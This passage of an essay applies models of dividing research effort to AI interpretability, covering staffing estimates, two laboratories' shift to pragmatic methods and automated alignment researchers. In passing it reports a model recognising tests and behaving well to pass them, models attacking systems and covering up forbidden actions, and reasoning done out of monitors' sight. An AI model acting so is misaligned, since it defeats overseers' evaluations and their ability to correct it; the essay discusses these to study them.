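In the last row, A's ceiling and the assumption's chance of being true are both 60%. So if A fails despite having plenty of staff, the assumption must be false, and B fails too.

In his own calculations, Kitcher instead assumes that the two methods can never both succeed. He did this to simplify the algebra, but it also describes methods whose main assumptions contradict each other. With the same return functions, the best split is then 13 and 7, which gives a 68.5% chance of success, a gain of almost 16 percentage points. A funder choosing a second method should therefore look for one that would work if the first method's main assumption were wrong.

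### Will researchers spread out by themselves?

The 20 teams would spread out if they wanted credit. Suppose each successful method brings a fixed amount of credit, shared equally among the teams working on it. With everyone on A, each team can expect 2.6% of that amount, while a team that moves to B alone can expect 6%. Teams keep moving until 13 are on A and 7 are on B, at which point no team gains by switching. That split gives a 57.8% chance of success, compared with about 52% if every team worked on A, the likelier method.

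Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar argument to explain why science rewards only the first person to make a discovery, however close others came. On this account, this priority rule allocates researchers between programmes in a way that benefits society. Someone who joins a crowded project will probably not be first, and so has a reason to look elsewhere.

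Losing a real race seems to do less harm than this. Stein (2021) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. If coming second does so little harm, researchers have less reason to avoid crowded areas. The paper discussed in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* argues that competition for priority also makes results less reliable.

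Researchers also need to know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but the hard one needed more people. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, most worked on the hard project. When each could see only about a third of the others, most chose the easy one. When each could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the hard project. Scientists who saw few colleagues behaved as if the field were small, in which case the easy project would have been the right choice.

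Muldoon and Weisberg found that self-interested scientists divide themselves badly between projects if they do not all know each project's true chances of success. Nobody knows these chances for interpretability methods, so there is serious reason to doubt that self-interest will divide the field well.

The same two philosophers had proposed a different kind of model in 2009. Weisberg's summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes it as a landscape in which each point is a research approach and the point's height is how much that approach would teach us. Scientists learn the shape of the landscape only by exploring it. In the original version, scientists who avoided approaches that others had already tried ("mavericks") did better than scientists who followed others.

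Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, reply that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also find errors in the 2009 argument and conclude that it had not shown any benefit from dividing labour. Johanna Thoma, another critic, built a version of the model in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps. The landscape models are therefore poor evidence for any particular number of mavericks. Kitcher's simpler point, that extra people on the same method add less and less, better supports the case for a minority method.

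### Who works on what

The table combines staff estimates from the 2025 Shallow Review with a judgement of what each approach depends on.

| Approach | Estimated staff | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | A model's behaviour comes from parts that people can describe |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | The same, and a second network can find those parts |
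| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Tools that work on today's models will help with later ones |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | Deception looks similar inside the model from one situation to the next |

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes the approach as applying light tools, such as probes, to concrete safety problems. The review puts more unusual ideas, including methods from physics, in a leftover category called *Other interpretability*. Both categories have the same staff estimate and name the same researchers, so adding the two estimates would probably count the same people twice.

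About five times as many people work on the first two approaches as on the third. If large models don't divide into parts that people can describe, the first two approaches both fail, much like the methods in the last row of the shared-assumption table.

That group is more varied than the totals show. SAEs are most useful if superposition is common and neurons if it is rare, so neurons would be a better second method than another SAE design. *Reverse engineering* also lists several projects by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others that break down a model's weights instead of its activations. These could succeed even if dictionaries of activations are the wrong tool.

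Probes and steering depend less on the big approaches. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. A researcher can use either tool without understanding the rest of the model, but usually has to know which concept to look for.

Researchers at different institutions are less independent of one another than their affiliations suggest. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere. Agreeing on problems is useful for a field, but a newcomer who finds the same priorities at five institutions may be hearing the opinion of one group of co-authors.

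AI companies employ many of these researchers, so when a company changes its team's goals, the effect is much the same as when a funder changes its grants. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported, could lead to another such decision.

### Two laboratories change direction

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models, to measure its progress. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task to validate their findings.

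The team's main example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not yield a better one.

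This is a good example of a simple tool solving an urgent problem, though it is only one case. It is hard to be sure how much of the 8% was behaviour the model had been hiding and how much was a side effect of changing its activations. DeepMind's team describes this as a core difficulty of such work.

The team does not want reverse engineering to stop, and calls it "one bet among several", but thinks the next researcher will probably do more good with proxy tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is more pessimistic. He said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of reverse engineering was probably dead.

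Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

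Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new needs. People have monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

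### Evidence or a new crowd?

The two announcements are some evidence that practical work deserves more staff, because each team would have had some reason to change even if the other had not. DeepMind's team had been disappointed by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Anthropic's had been investigating real incidents.

The DeepMind and Anthropic teams also share influences that have little to do with which strategy is better. Both work for companies that need to test and release models, and both have seen the same incidents. Suppose that such a team has an 80% chance of turning to practical work if that is the better strategy, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If both teams turned to it independently, their decisions would multiply the odds that it is better by about 1.8. If one team followed the other, the odds would be multiplied by only about 1.3. The actual case was probably somewhere in between,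 since DeepMind's team used Anthropic's work as its leading example.

It is less risky for researchers to agree on a test than on a method, because many methods can compete on the same proxy task. Still, a bad test can exclude good research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability research has to do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that don't. Only work that beats the baseline survives, and the work that explains the most may not be included.

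DeepMind's team recognises that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by noticing when a model writes that it should lie, but miss a model that deceives people without saying so. All proxy tasks on current models depend on the assumption that success will carry over to later models. If it does not, many different practical methods could fail at the same time.

A smaller concentration may already be forming around the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 and which shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. By October there was also an R-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had announced a J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, with free code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to help choose which neurons to study.

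This looks a lot like the run of SAE designs in 2024, and an error in the original lens could affect all of these projects. One encouraging difference is that Ayonrinde and Lindsey judged their version by whether it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which tells us more than a reconstruction score. SAE research also continues at Anthropic. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new type of SAE in *Circuits Updates*.

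### Long-term understanding and top-down methods

People who still favour reverse engineering think it could achieve something practical tools cannot. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. A probe that catches most lies would be useful but would not give that guarantee. The value of such a guarantee is a reason to keep some people on reverse engineering even if success is unlikely, but it does not show how likely success is.

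Another argument is that nobody can plan the most important discoveries. One commenter under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled to justify their work with a ten-year plan. A second commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. Both can be right, and a field can act on both views by giving most of its researchers practical goals and leaving a minority free to ignore them.

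Some evidence suggests that understanding AI systems has unexpected benefits. Potts lists several cases in which interpretability research improved AI systems. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. In most of these cases, though, the research made models more capable, so they are weaker evidence about safety.

Cammarata thinks research can be ambitious and still get quick feedback. He wants researchers, helped by AI agents, to study neurons directly through many fast experiments, and he thinks the long-term outlook is far better than he had feared. If he is right, DeepMind's team gave up on reverse engineering partly because of problems with SAEs. But finding readable neurons is still far from explaining a model's behaviour, so his results justify more staff for this approach but don't show that the turn to practical work was a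 mistake.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability for much longer and left it out of a 2021 list of problems in AI safety. He prefers top-down methods, which start from a concept such as honesty and look for how the network as a whole represents it. He expressed his doubts before the disappointing SAE results, so they deserve more weight than criticism made afterwards. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also fits his view, since Lindsey's team knew which concept it wanted to steer and did not need a complete list of the network's parts.

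Top-down methods, however, are least useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, which is where SAEs and neurons have done best. The two approaches tend to fail on different problems, so they are good candidates for a field that divides its effort. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each right about something important but miss something.

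### When concentration makes sense

A method may need many people before it produces anything. Kitcher models this with a second return function, which rises slowly at first, speeds up at a critical mass, and then levels off. Suppose that each of the two methods needs all 20 teams to reach its ceiling. Putting everyone on A then gives a 60% chance of success, while a split of 15 and 5 gives only 53%, because five teams reach less than a sixth of B's ceiling. But if eight teams are enough for each method, the field can fully staff both and has a 72% chance of success.

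Interpretability has probably been closer to the second case. Training good SAEs for large models required a big laboratory, but small groups could test both SAEs and neurons with published tools. The value of shared tools is therefore a better reason to concentrate effort on building them than to have everyone use them afterwards.

Limited time is a better argument for concentrating effort. Kitcher assumes that the methods' relative chances of success are the same over any period, which is false if one of them needs ten years. DeepMind's team puts substantial probability on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, arriving within two to five years of the team's announcement. It gives extra weight to research that would produce results by then. If little time remains, slow methods should lose staff even if they would eventually explain more.

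Methods like reverse engineering should still keep some researchers, because nobody knows the deadline and researchers can't change methods quickly. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* discusses how hard it is in practice to move scientists between methods, and therefore stresses training and recruitment. If every new student learns only to build probes, the field will find it hard to return to reverse engineering after a breakthrough.

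### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could change how research effort should be divided by making research labour much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten types of bad behaviour, such as deception and excessive flattery, in another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the scores to improve its next attempt.

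The strongest methods reduced all ten types of behaviour and worked on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

If there are many more workers, Kitcher's formula favours dividing them among methods, because the most popular method quickly runs out of useful work. But agents built on the same model may share preferences, as students of one mentor do. If a hundred copies of Claude choose the same method, their choices should count as closer to one opinion than a hundred. Simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that identical advice can make a community settle too early.

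Human starting ideas could still be valuable if they lead agents to try a wider range of approaches, even if they do not raise the average score. To test this, researchers could run agents many times with and without these ideas and count the different approaches the agents try. They could also compare agents built on models from different companies.

Agents may also draw effort towards problems that are easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research in general is enormously challenging. If measurable problems take less human effort because of agents, people should probably spend more of their own time on problems that are hard to measure.

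### Rules for dividing effort

Funders and laboratories can't calculate the best split because they don't know how each method's returns vary with effort, but they can reserve a minimum share for alternatives. In the 20-team example, three teams on B, or 15% of the field, capture more than four-fifths of the possible gain. A similar share seems a sensible starting point for interpretability, as long as it goes to methods that don't depend on the favoured method's main assumption. It should also support a few groups large enough to make progress, for several years at a time, instead of many people working alone for six months.

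Funders should pay for comparisons with baselines before a method becomes popular. The priority rule does little to encourage this work, because a researcher gets more credit for a new method than for showing that an old one does just as well. The cost is often small, as it was for the partly random SAEs that Korznikov's team trained. People who did not develop the method should do the comparison, and they should choose the baselines and the test before seeing any results.

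Laboratories should also publish null results, even if only in a page recording the model, the method, the time spent and what happened. Readers could then see how many groups had tried a method, as well as how many had succeeded. A regularly updated list of who is working on what would help too, because the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation crowded into the easy project when they could not see what enough of their colleagues were working on.

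A team that expands its work on a method should write down what would make it cut back. In mid-2024, for example, a laboratory could have committed to moving half of its SAE staff to other work unless SAE probes beat linear probes on at least one test with unfamiliar prompts by the following spring. Without such a condition, supporters can respond to each bad result by proposing a slightly different test, as researchers on the serotonin transporter gene did with different kinds of stress. If a method fails its test, the team should cut it to the minimum share rather than drop it, in case the result was due to chance or better tools arrive later.

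Practical interpretability also needs such a condition. A laboratory could take the probes and steering directions that pass its proxy tasks on one generation of models, rebuild them by the same method for the next generation, and check whether they still work. If they repeatedly fail, the laboratory should move people back to long-term research, even if scores on current models are still improving.
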